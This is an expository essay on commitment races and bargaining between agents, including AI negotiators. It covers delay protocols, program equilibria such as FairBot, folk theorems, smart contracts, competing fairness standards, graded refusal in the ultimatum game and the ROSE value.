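3. When the delay is over, the party reveals its decision. Anyone who learns the decision earlier can cancel the commitment, so the party has good reason to keep it secret.
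4. A party can make its decision depend on another party's decision only if its own delay ends later.

Suppose the delay is one minute and two parties are dividing 10 units. A publishes a demand for 6. One second later B, who hasn't yet seen it, also publishes a demand for 6. If these were Schelling's letters, both parties would be bound and would get nothing. Under the protocol, they have most of a minute to notice that the demands total 12 and that A's came first. A seals a decision to confirm, and B seals a decision to withdraw if A confirms. When they reveal their decisions, A's demand becomes binding and B's lapses, so B can take the remaining 4.

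B could instead confirm unconditionally and hope that A withdraws. A does better to withdraw and take 4 only if she thinks the chance that B will do this is above one-third. The protocol makes the order of publication a focal point. Both know who published first, and only B can make his decision depend on A's, so both have a reason to expect B to yield.

A simpler rule, under which each party commits to yield if it is second to commit, would also work in Chicken. The rule is harder to use when nobody can list all the possible commitments in advance, or when it isn't obvious which ones conflict. The delay lets the parties examine the commitments that others have actually made, which matters more when there are many parties.

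The delay also leaves time to improve on a hasty result. Suppose B finds a way to increase the total to 12 units, but only if A drops her original demand. He offers her 7 and would keep 5, so both would gain. A will not drop her demand unless she can be sure that B will keep his word, but the fourth rule prevents her from making her decision depend on his later one. An additional rule therefore lets B give her permission to do this, and lets her refuse it. A might keep refusing in the hope of a better offer until time runs out, so the protocol also needs a cut-off after which B can make no new offers.

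### Whether the race moves, and who enforces the delay

The protocol doesn't remove the race to publish first. In the example, being one second earlier was worth 2 units to A. The protocol is meant to leave a single race at the beginning and make everything after it independent of speed.

The protocol could make the opening race more intense because it removes much of the fear of a clash, which Schelling thought would restrain parties from committing. If A expects a second party to withdraw, she may as well demand 9 and leave B with 1. Being first is then worth 8 units instead of 2. The parties avoid the worst outcome but may divide the units very unequally, and they still make their opening demands with little thought.

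Several of the rules are meant to prevent a second race at the deadline. If parties could end the delay early, each would hurry to do so. If they could reveal their decisions early, B might announce that he had confirmed and leave A to back down. Even submitting a sealed decision immediately could suggest that a party did not intend to withdraw, so the protocol may also need a minimum wait before anyone can submit one.

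A party might get around the secrecy rule by using a trusted third party. B could announce that he will confirm, then pay the third party to seal that decision for him. Nobody else would know the code needed to cancel his commitment, and the third party's reputation would make the announcement believable. This would in effect commit B before the deadline and give A a reason to hire a third party sooner. The proposal does not yet prevent this.

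Sealed messages do work in a narrower setting. *Commitment Against Front-Running Attacks* analyses blockchain users who see someone else's pending transaction and try to get their own in first. A protocol in which users submit a sealed message and reveal it later requires an extra message and adds a delay, but it prevents the most severe attacks and still lets honest users compete to go first. There, the blockchain controls the order of transactions, which is what the users are competing over, whereas bargainers dividing 10 units can bind themselves outside the protocol.

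Critics of the boomerang protocol objected that A would rather make an ordinary irrevocable commitment. The reply was that A loses almost nothing by using the protocol, since her commitment becomes final first and B can still withdraw after that. This is a good answer for a party that expects to be first, but a party that expects to be second has more to gain by committing outside the protocol. If B can bind himself irrevocably and show A the proof before she finalizes her decision, she does better to withdraw.

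The protocol therefore depends on everyone using the same system and on someone punishing those who don't. Punishing others also harms the punisher, so each party would prefer that someone else do it. Agreement might be easier to reach before anyone knows who will be fastest or strongest, because a party that already has an advantage would have little reason to accept the delay. Punishment also requires the others to notice that a party has bound itself elsewhere. They could check a contract on a rival blockchain fairly easily, but it would be much harder to tell when an AI system had altered its own code, or when a party had staked its reputation.

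A party may also confirm a clashing demand and accept the loss to gain a reputation for ruthlessness in later dealings. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but honest parties would lose the benefit of their good records. Giving only the ruthless parties new identities would not help, since others would learn to distrust anyone without a history.

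## Commitments that depend on other commitments

The boomerang protocol lets each party withdraw after seeing what the others published. A party could instead make its commitment conditional, binding itself to cooperate only with those who have bound themselves in the same way. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries negotiating over the climate might do this by passing laws whose force depends on the terms of other countries' laws. Such conditions can be circular, as with the two travellers who each wait to hear what the other will do. In the 1980s, computer scientists and economists avoided this circularity by letting each commitment refer to the text of the others.

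### A program that recognises itself

In a program game, each party submits a program that can read the other programs before it acts. The two partners from the earlier example could play such a game, this time without the option to quit.

| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in it.

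Now suppose both submit the program "if the other program's code equals mine, cooperate; otherwise cheat". The codes match, so both cooperate and get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program cheats and A gets at most 2. The same holds for B, so neither gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz named such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program through works by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz.

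The program compares the two texts instead of predicting what the other party will do. This comparison takes one step and always gives an answer, whereas "I'll cooperate if you will" requires each party to predict a choice that depends on its own. The program also never cooperates with one that cheats, so a party that submits it cannot end up with 0. But the bad equilibrium remains, because if B's program always cheats, A can do no better than cheat too.

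### What the folk theorems promise

A folk theorem describes the full range of payoffs that equilibria can sustain. Tennenholtz's theorem for program games uses each party's minimax payoff, which is the most it can get when the others act to minimise its payoff. Under the theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the parties can produce it by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising, and it gives each of them at least its minimax payoff. The theorem also restricts the programs so that none runs forever.

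The proof generalises the matching program. Each program plays its part of the target outcome if the other programs are the expected ones. If one party has submitted a different program, the rest hold that party to its minimax payoff.

Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) replaced programs with abstract commitment devices that respond to one another. They proved that in a two-player game such devices can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minimax payoff. Feasible payoffs include those that require coordinated randomisation, such as letting one coin toss decide which of two drivers goes straight. If each driver tossed a separate coin, they would sometimes crash. Commitment is voluntary, so each player may play the original game without using a device.

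In Chicken, each driver's minimax payoff is 1, because a driver can always swerve. Conditional commitments can therefore sustain every outcome except the crash, including mutual swerving, which is not an equilibrium without them. In the division game the minimax payoff is 0, so they can sustain every division.

Wasteful outcomes can also be equilibria. Suppose both programs demand 3 if they match and 10 if they don't. Each party gets 3 and 4 units go unclaimed, yet neither can do better by switching programs, because the other's program would then demand all 10. In the ordinary division game, either party could have asked for 7. Lopsided outcomes can be equilibria too. In the partners' game, B's program can cheat a third of the time while A's always cooperates. B then gets 3.33 and A gets 2, no more than A would get if both always cheated.

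Bastianello and Ismail study commitments that respond to actions, and assume that everyone gets the worst payoff in the game if the commitments fail to settle on an outcome. With four or more players, every combination of actions can then be an equilibrium, however bad, because the players can set their conditions so that no single player can produce a consistent outcome by changing alone.

### Recognising programs that are not identical

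Exact matching can fail over trivial differences. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a 2016 paper, gives the example of two programs that are identical except for a comment added to one of them. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but it causes the two to cheat each other. A party could add a list of acceptable variants, but someone would have to write the list in advance and the other party would have to accept it.

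*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces comparing texts with searching for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, within ordinary arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise cheats. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each looks for a proof about the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem guarantees that it can prove P itself. The argument runs as follows:

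1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each then cooperates, because that is its rule, so P is true.
4. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The result holds even if the two programs use different programming languages, and a version that searches only proofs up to some length also works if the limit is high enough. FairBot passes up a gain when it cooperates with a program that would have cooperated regardless. Barasz and colleagues add PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but cheats an unconditional cooperator to get the 4.

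It is hard to prove what the other program will do when it is a large neural network that nobody can easily interpret. Running it is easier, so a program could simulate the other and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution (2019) was to cooperate without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise to simulate the other program and copy the result.

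Suppose that probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, they run a chain of 19 simulations on average, which ends when one program cooperates outright. Each program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both original programs are certain to cooperate. A program that always cheats gets 2 from such an opponent 95% of the time and 4 otherwise. Its average of 2.1 is well below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

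The method fails with three parties because each program would have to simulate two others. Each simulation would then start 1.9 more on average, so the process might never end. Simulating one party picked at random doesn't always work either. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three parties get 6 each if all cooperate, and B or C could get 11 by defecting alone. To make defecting unprofitable for B, C has to defect as well while A takes units from B, which leaves him with 5. But if A simulates only B and sees him defect, she can't tell whether he started it or is helping to punish C.

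Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to determine how many rounds of simulation to run. Each round depends only on earlier rounds, so the process ends, and A can identify who defected first. The programs can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff. Programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem without this shared sequence.

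In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose a looser method, in which a language model reads the other party's code and judges what it will do. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with introducing the approach. A comment added to the code should not mislead the model, but the model's judgment is not a proof, so the parties again risk misreading each other, as they do with any imperfectly observed commitment.

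### Programs aimed at different divisions

All of these programs help parties that already agree on what counts as cooperation. Only one action does in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the division game a program has to specify which division it will cooperate with, and the folk theorems permit any of them.

Suppose A's program demands 6 if B's is the program that accepts 4, and demands 10 otherwise. B's program demands 5 if A's is the program that also demands 5, and demands 10 otherwise. Each program is part of a program equilibrium, but the two equilibria are different. Neither program's condition is met, so both demand 10 and get nothing.

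The threat to demand 10 hurts even generous parties. If A aims at 4/6 and B aims at 6/4, each is content with 4. In the ordinary division game, both would ask for 4 and get it, wasting 2 units. With matching programs, both get nothing. Proof or simulation could prevent this loss if each program accepted any opponent that left it at least 4. Neither technique would help two parties who each insist on 6, unless they first shared a standard of fairness that determined which division to write into their programs.

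Even a party that reads its opponent's code perfectly can end up in conflict, because it has to choose its own program before it sees the other's. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two people whose AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

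Each person thinks the other has probably submitted a program that demands its owner's favourite slot unless the other program unconditionally demands the other slot. That is a reasonable guess, since such a program gets its owner's favourite slot against programs that give way and avoids a clash with programs that don't. The best reply to it is to demand one's own favourite slot unconditionally. Both people therefore do this, and because their favourite slots differ, the meeting never happens.

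### "Unless you have committed to something incompatible"

The obvious fix is the escape clause mentioned earlier. Each party demands 6 of the 10 units unless the other has committed to an incompatible demand, in which case it takes what is left.

We will call that program flexible, and we will call a program firm if it always demands 6. When two flexible programs meet, both have a reason to back down, so they need a rule for that case. We assume they split the units equally.

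| | B is flexible | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **A is firm** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, except that the players choose programs instead of choosing whether to swerve. A does better to be firm if she thinks the chance that B is firm is below 20%. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each is firm 20% of the time, so they clash in 4% of meetings.

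The table overstates the benefit of the escape clause because it fixes a firm party's demand at 6. A rival who knows about the clause can demand more, as DiGiovanni warned, perhaps 9. If both parties reason this way, a firm party demands 9, and a flexible party that meets a firm one gets 1. Being firm is then the better choice as long as the chance that the other party is firm is below 80%. In the equilibrium where both randomise, they clash 64% of the time. The clause was supposed to prevent conflict, but the more it concedes, the more a party can gain by not having one when its rival does.

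The argument depends on B knowing about the clause, or at least expecting it. If B locked in a demand for 6 without knowing anything about A's program, the clause saves A 4 units and has no downside for her.

A could limit the damage by refusing to accept less than 4. B would then gain nothing by demanding 9, but if he has already bound himself to 7, they fight. Or her program could demand all 10 units from anyone who has made a firm demand above 5. This would discourage B if he expected it, but if he makes such a demand anyway, she loses the 4 units she could have had. Renegotiation programs, discussed later, change only what happens after demands clash.

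### When the parties also have secrets

So far each party has known everything about the game except the other's commitment. Private information can also cause conflict, and a party may be unable to prove what it knows without making itself vulnerable. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over territory.

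To put numbers on their example, suppose the territory is worth 10 and a war costs each country 1. B wins 70% of the time if his army is strong and 30% if it is weak. A thinks there is an 80% chance that it is weak. War is worth 6 to a strong B and 2 to a weak one, so A can offer him 6 and be sure of peace, or offer 2 and fight if he turns out to be strong. The low offer gives her 6.8 on average and the high one gives her 4, so she offers 2, and they go to war one time in five.

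A strong B gets 6 from that war and A gets 2, whereas a split of 7 and 3 would make each of them better off by 1. But if B lets inspectors see his army, they will also discover its weak point, which A could then attack. If B would lose more from the attack than he would gain from the settlement, he keeps the inspectors out.

A conditional commitment can cover disclosure as well as action. B's device reveals his information only if A's device is one that will agree to the split and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. The devices can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each party, given its private information, at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and disclosed nothing to it. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges (2013) also required that nobody gain by lying about their information. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't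 need that condition, because a device can check what the other discloses.

The first version of these devices recognises only exact counterparts, so it is as brittle as the matching program. DiGiovanni and Clifton build a sturdier version using Oesterheld's simulation method. They present the scheme as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities. The scheme also has the equilibrium selection problem. Once A knows that B is strong, any split that gives B between 6 and 8 is better than war for both, but A and B would each like to write a different one into the devices.

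### When only one side can look

In program games, every player can read the other players' code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers games in which only one player can simulate the other. The simulating player gives up some payoff to do this and then makes the best reply.

When the only obstacle is a lack of trust, letting one party run the other's code first can help both. In the paper's main example, Alice could let a company's AI system manage her $100,000. If the system is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company could program it to take everything, so she declines. If she can pay $7,000 to run the code first, there is an equilibrium in which the company cheats only 7% of the time. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

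The result is different in Chicken. Suppose B can simulate A and always does, because simulating her earns him even a tiny reward. A knows that he will see her choice and respond to it, so she goes straight and he swerves. This eliminates the equilibrium in which she swerves and the one in which both randomise. B's ability to simulate A has made him the follower. Kovařík and colleagues find the same effect in a game involving a threat. If the target is known to check whether a threat is real, the other party has a reason to make it real, so the ability to simulate can create threats that would otherwise have had no force.

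The ability to simulate another player can hurt the player who has it, and sometimes both players, even if using it is free and optional, because the other player expects it to be used. Suppose two people could each earn 100 from a joint project, with one of them keeping the money behind a password. If the other can simulate her partner and learn the password, she will take the money. Her partner foresees this and never joins the project, so neither earns the 100.

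These results assume that the simulator always makes the best reply to what it sees, which an updateless agent would not necessarily do.

### What a smart contract would have to do

All these schemes need something that makes the programs binding and lets the parties read them. One candidate is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its own terms. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, most of whom work at blockchain organisations, favour this approach in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), but describe many ways in which real contracts fall short of the theory.

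A contract can only take into account the commitments that reach it. A party that wants to move first could flood the network so that the others' messages don't get through, which would turn a simultaneous choice into a sequential one. Whoever orders the messages has a similar power, because it can put its own first. In the theoretical model, all the programs arrive together and nobody controls the order.

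The parties also need assurance that the program in the contract is the one that will act. Cryptography can prove this, but Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that the proof slowed a network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by a factor of 10 to 20. Most real contracts instead watch for violations and penalise them. A penalty deters only if it exceeds what a party could gain by breaking the contract, so this method is weakest when the stakes are highest. Sun and colleagues mention a case in which someone exploited such a gap between penalty and gain, causing a $20 million loss.

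*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* observes that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. For example, a firm may not want rivals to read the program that negotiates for it. It could instead give the code to a trusted intermediary that vouches for it, but the intermediary could take bribes to vouch for something false, and a single party may be unable to prove it.

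Each of these problems grows with the number of parties. If ten parties must all submit matching programs and each has a 95% chance of getting it right, they all match only about 60% of the time. The punishments in the folk theorems target a lone deviator, so the contract has to identify who deviated. The theorems don't protect against several parties deviating together. One party might also pose as many, which is easier for software agents than for people. The contract would therefore have to verify who the parties are before applying a rule that depends on what each has committed to.

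## Fairness standards, and what to do when they differ

Programs that can read one another still need a division to aim for, and a shared standard of fairness could supply one. Economists have proposed several standards, each derived from axioms that sound reasonable. These standards give the same division when the two parties' positions are symmetrical, but often give different ones otherwise.

### Three bargaining solutions

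A bargaining solution starts from the payoffs the parties could reach together and the disagreement point, which is what each gets without an agreement. Let a and b be the payoffs of A and B under a proposed agreement, and dA and dB their payoffs at the disagreement point. Let mA and mB be the most each could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point.

| Solution | The efficient outcome it selects |
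|---|---|
| Nash (1950) | The one with the largest product (a − dA) × (b − dB) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (1975) | The one where (a − dA)/(b − dB) equals (mA − dA)/(mB − dB) |
| Egalitarian (Kalai, 1977) | The one where the smaller of the two gains is as large as possible |

The egalitarian solution is a special case of the proportional solution that Dutta's bargaining model selects.

Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, each worth 1 to whoever gets it, except that B has no use for more than 5. If they fail to agree, both get 0. When B gets b units, the product of their gains is b(10 − b), which is largest at b = 5, so Nash's solution is 5/5. The egalitarian solution is also 5/5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes each person's gain proportional to the most they could get, which is 10 for A and 5 for B, so A gets about 6.67 and B about 3.33.

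All three solutions are efficient and impartial, meaning that if the parties swapped positions, they would swap payoffs. They differ over three other axioms.

Nash's solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing unchosen options leaves the choice unchanged. If B could use all 10 units, all of these solutions would give 5/5. B's limit removes only outcomes in which he gets more than 5, so under this axiom the split should stay 5/5. The egalitarian solution also satisfies the axiom, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not, because it depends on the most each party could get, and the limit lowers that amount for B.

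Kalai and Smorodinsky replace Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition. If the most B can get does not fall at any level of A's payoff, and the most A can get stays the same, B should not end up with less. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose A and B can have 7.5 each, or 10 for one and nothing for the other, or any lottery over these outcomes. Nash's solution is 7.5 each, with a product of 56.25. Now add an option that gives A 10 and B 7. Its product is 70, so Nash's solution moves there and B loses 0.5, although his prospects have only improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each of them about 7.69.

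The third axiom is that the choice should not depend on the scale used to measure each party's payoffs. Doubling all of B's payoff numbers doesn't change what he wants, and it changes neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's. It does change the egalitarian solution. If each unit counts as 2 for B, equal gains require 6.67 units for A and 3.33 for B, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. So anyone who uses the egalitarian solution needs a way to compare the two parties' gains.

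A and B can therefore each defend the standard that suits them. A can say that each party should get the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, and B can say that outcomes nobody was going to choose should not affect his share. If A commits to 6.67 and B commits to 5, the demands total 11.67 and both get nothing. Kokotajlo used this pair of standards in *The Commitment Races problem* for his two AI systems that end up at war. If each party had instead committed to the standard that favours the other, they would have asked for 5 and 3.33 and lost only the 1.67 units left unclaimed.

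### Agents trained on different standards

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this kind of clash normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They consider companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them, each with its own idea of a fair outcome. They represent each idea as a welfare function, which scores outcomes according to both parties' payoffs.

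In one game, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get 0. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, and tossing a fair coin between them gives the largest product of expected payoffs (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either concert). Welfare functions can at least rule out some outcomes. For example, no impartial function would favour payoffs of 1 for the first player and 11 for the second over payoffs of 15 and 10.

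Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when independently trained agents meet. In one version, the agents were small neural networks that used a form of tit-for-tat. They learned one policy that maximised a given welfare function and another that punished a partner who departed from it. Some agents maximised the total reward, and others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality. The researchers then paired agents from different training runs and scored each pair. A score of 1 meant the best possible result under at least one of the welfare functions, and 0 meant that cooperation had failed.

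In two games with a single obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from different runs typically cooperated. In two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when the partners shared a welfare function and sharply when they did not. The more elaborate bargaining game took place on a grid with two kinds of coin. Players could collect the first kind only by reaching it together, and it was worth more to one player than to the other. A player could collect the second kind alone. Total reward was highest if the players always took the joint coin, but rewards would be more equal if the disadvantaged player sometimes took a solo coin. The table gives the tit-for-tat agents' average scores in this game.

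| First player's standard | Second player maximises total | Second player also values equality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Also values equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Mismatched agents scored 0.12 with the standards assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped, probably because the joint coin favours one player. When each agent has the standard that favours its own side, the disadvantaged player takes solo coins and its partner punishes it. When the standards are swapped, each agent asks for less than the other would allow, as A and B did when they asked for 5 and 3.33. Different standards therefore need not cause conflict, but each company has a reason to give its negotiator the standard that favours its own side, and conflict results when both do.

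One remedy is to accept either standard, as some of the agents did. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again from its own list before considering punishment. Making one agent flexible raised the score of the worst pairing from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility by insisting on one standard, which the flexible agent then follows, just as a flexible program gives way to a firm one.

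These experiments show that training can produce a clash of standards, but not how often this would happen outside the laboratory. The agents knew each other's rewards exactly. The researchers wrote the list of standards by hand, and in the concert game they discarded agents that failed to learn their assigned standard. Several of the researchers belonged to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that in 2026 published an agenda for methods that do not require agents to agree on what is fair.

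### Letting a coin decide

Parties who cannot agree on one outcome may be able to agree on a lottery. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, the parties act according to a random signal, and no party gains by departing from it if the others follow it. For example, the drivers in Chicken can toss a fair coin to decide who goes straight. The driver who loses the toss does not gain by going straight anyway, because that would cause a crash.

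With the payoffs used here, each driver expects 2.5 from this coin, less than the 2.83 from randomising separately, because the coin never lets both swerve. A device that gives each driver a private instruction can do better. Suppose it tells both to swerve 11 times in 13, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen at random, to go straight. A driver told to swerve knows there is an 11/12 chance that the other was told the same. Going straight would average 2.83, the same as swerving, so the driver has no reason to disobey. The two never crash, and each expects 2.92.

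In a symmetrical game, a fair coin is an obvious choice. Stastny and colleagues note that every impartial welfare function recommends it in the symmetrical version of the concert game. In the division where B can use only 5 units, the parties could toss a coin between 5/5 and 6.67/3.33, but nothing about the problem makes even odds the natural choice. A would like the coin to favour 6.67/3.33. Each extra ten percentage points gives her about 0.17 more units on average and B 0.17 fewer, so bargaining over the odds is another way of bargaining over the units.

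A shared signal can still reduce the damage from a disagreement. Suppose both parties see the same random number between 0 and 1. A will demand 6.67 if the number is below 0.8 and 5 otherwise, because she thinks her standard should apply with 80% probability. B thinks it should apply with 50% probability, so he will settle for 3.33 if the number is below 0.5 and demand 5 otherwise. They clash only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.8, which happens 30% of the time. Without the signal, two parties committed to their own standards would clash every time. But the parties need to agree to watch the same signal and use it to choose between the same two divisions.

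### Graded refusal

Graded refusal needs less agreement, because each party applies its own standard. The usual setting is the ultimatum game. As Yudkowsky describes it in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), a proposer makes a single offer to divide $10, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers will offer very little to a responder who is known to accept anything. A responder who refuses everything below $5 removes the incentive to make low offers, but gets nothing from a proposer who sincerely thinks an offer of $4 is fair.

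Yudkowsky's solution is to accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates his rule for a split of 10 units. If A proposes to keep 6 and B thinks an equal split is fair, B accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. A then expects slightly less than the 5 she could have had for certain by proposing an equal split.

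| A proposes to keep | B is offered | B accepts with probability just under | A expects just under | B expects about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 6.67 | 3.33 | 75% | 5 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 2 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

In the row for 6.67, A uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and B uses the Nash standard. They now trade about three times in four, whereas two rigid commitments would always have left both with nothing. Even an offer of 1 succeeds more than half the time, because B only aims to make sure that A doesn't gain from her greed, not to hurt her in proportion to it.

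In general, B accepts with a probability just below (f − c)/(x − c), where x is what A would get from her proposal, f is what B considers fair for her, and c is what she gets if he refuses. The more a refusal hurts A, the less often B has to refuse. In Chicken, suppose B has locked his wheel straight and A thinks it fair for both to swerve. B would get 4 if only A swerved, 3 if both did, and −10 from a crash. A therefore accepts, by swerving, with a probability just under 13/14, or about 93%. This makes B's expected payoff just under 3, so he gains nothing over the fair outcome by locking his wheel.

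This challenges the first step of Kokotajlo's argument, that an agent who learns of a credible commitment gives in to it. A almost always gives in, but B still has no reason to commit if he foresees her policy. If he doesn't foresee it, the policy lowers her payoff without changing his behaviour. She then gets about 0.21 on average, compared with 1 from always swerving and −10 from never swerving.

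A should not apply the rule to everything in her way. If a boulder rolls toward her car, refusing to swerve 7% of the time deters nobody. A rival who has made himself as unresponsive as a boulder is a harder case. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that A should then aim her refusal at his earlier decision to become unresponsive. If schemers often disguised themselves as boulders, others would start to suspect all boulders, and the disguise would stop working.

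### How large the penalty should be

Responders must accept less often if some others are easier to exploit. Suppose 10% of the people A might meet would always accept 3.33. If the rest accept 75% of the time, she expects more than 5 from demanding 6.67. To remove her gain, the rest have to accept less than about 72% of the time. If half of responders always accept, the rest have to accept less than half the time. If more than three-quarters always accept, she expects more than 5 even if everyone else always refuses.

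Yudkowsky had recognised this problem in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which presented an earlier version of the idea without random refusal. He imagined two programs playing four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if neither ever does. Suppose you are one of the programs, and the other offers a deal worth 9 to you and 14 to itself. Accepting would invite every program that could read your code to offer you the same deal. But suppose the other program sincerely thinks that 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair. You can safely accept a deal that gives you 10 and it 11, because it gets less than the 12 it would get from the deal you consider fair.

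Yudkowsky's principle was to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than under a fair one. Each party would list bargains, starting with the one it considers fair, with each later bargain worse for both parties, such as 100/100, then 98/99, then 96/98. The parties would settle on a bargain both could accept, or not cooperate if their standards were too far apart.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed dropping the penalty and giving each party what the other considers its fair share. In the division where B can use only 5 units, A would get the 5 that Nash's solution allots her, and B would get the 3.33 that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution allots him. Neither could gain by claiming more, because a party's claim doesn't affect its own payoff. Because they disagree about what is fair, the remaining 1.67 units would go to neither of them.

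Random refusal can produce the same averages. Suppose A and B announce their demands for 6.67 and 5 at the same time, and each then uses the rule to decide whether to accept the other's offer. B accepts 75% of the time and A accepts two-thirds of the time, so both refuse only about 8% of the time. If each party that accepts takes just what it was offered, A gets 5 on average and B gets 3.33. A result from Stastny and colleagues implies that the parties cannot do better while both follow policies that nobody can exploit. If A could get more than 5 against a policy that enforces Nash's solution, she would gain by departing from that solution.

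In Armstrong's version, A has no reason to care what B receives. A commenter pointed out that a slight dislike of B, or a random error, could therefore lead her to claim almost everything, since she would lose nothing by it. A small penalty for claiming too much prevents this. The penalty can be tiny if the parties trust each other's reasoning, but Yudkowsky replied that with no penalty, each agent would gain by adopting a standard that exploits the few pushovers it might meet. Two agents that had both done this would lose a great deal when they met.

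*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalizes the idea. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, and the players choose an efficient outcome from those that all the sets contain. At least one such outcome always exists if every player has an acceptable response to whatever the others do and these responses change smoothly. In one example, two players get 1 each if both fully cooperate. Each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8, and lowers the most it will let the other get by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls below 1.1. They settle at about 0.77 each, so their disagreement reduces their payoffs by less than a quarter.

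### A standard that resists threats

Graded refusal needs a fair outcome as its starting point, but the usual bargaining solutions depend on the disagreement point, so a party can improve its share by making disagreement worse for the other. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, B can use all of them, and B acquires a weapon that would leave A 4 units worse off if they failed to agree. The Nash and egalitarian solutions both change from 5/5 to 3/7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes less, to about 4.17/5.83, but B still gains from acquiring the weapon.

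Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on decision theory, proposed an alternative called the ROSE value in 2022. The name stands for random-order surplus extraction. The basic version is for two parties who can pay each other, and it averages over two orders of play. When A has the initiative, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A considers each action she could take. In response, B would do whatever is best for himself.
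2. She could instead pay him just enough to do whatever gives the two of them the largest total.
3. She works out which action would leave her with the most after this payment. The amount she would have left is her extractable surplus, SA.
4. B offers her that amount if she will play her part in the outcome with the largest total overall, T. He keeps the rest.

The parties then swap roles. A's ROSE value is the average of her two results, (T + SA − SB)/2, and B's is (T + SB − SA)/2.

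Now suppose A has a button that destroys 100 of B's payoff whatever he does. Pressing it reduces the total by 100, but it also reduces by 100 the payoff B would get by acting only in his own interest, so A cannot extract any more from him than before. If the button had no effect on the negotiation, nobody would have a reason to build one.

When nothing can happen without both parties' agreement, a ROSE outcome is at least as good for each of them as a fair coin toss in which the winner dictates the terms and the loser can walk away. In the division where B has the weapon, whichever party won the toss would take all 10 units, so the ROSE outcome remains 5/5. The disagreement point matters only when it limits how much the winner could demand without the loser walking away.

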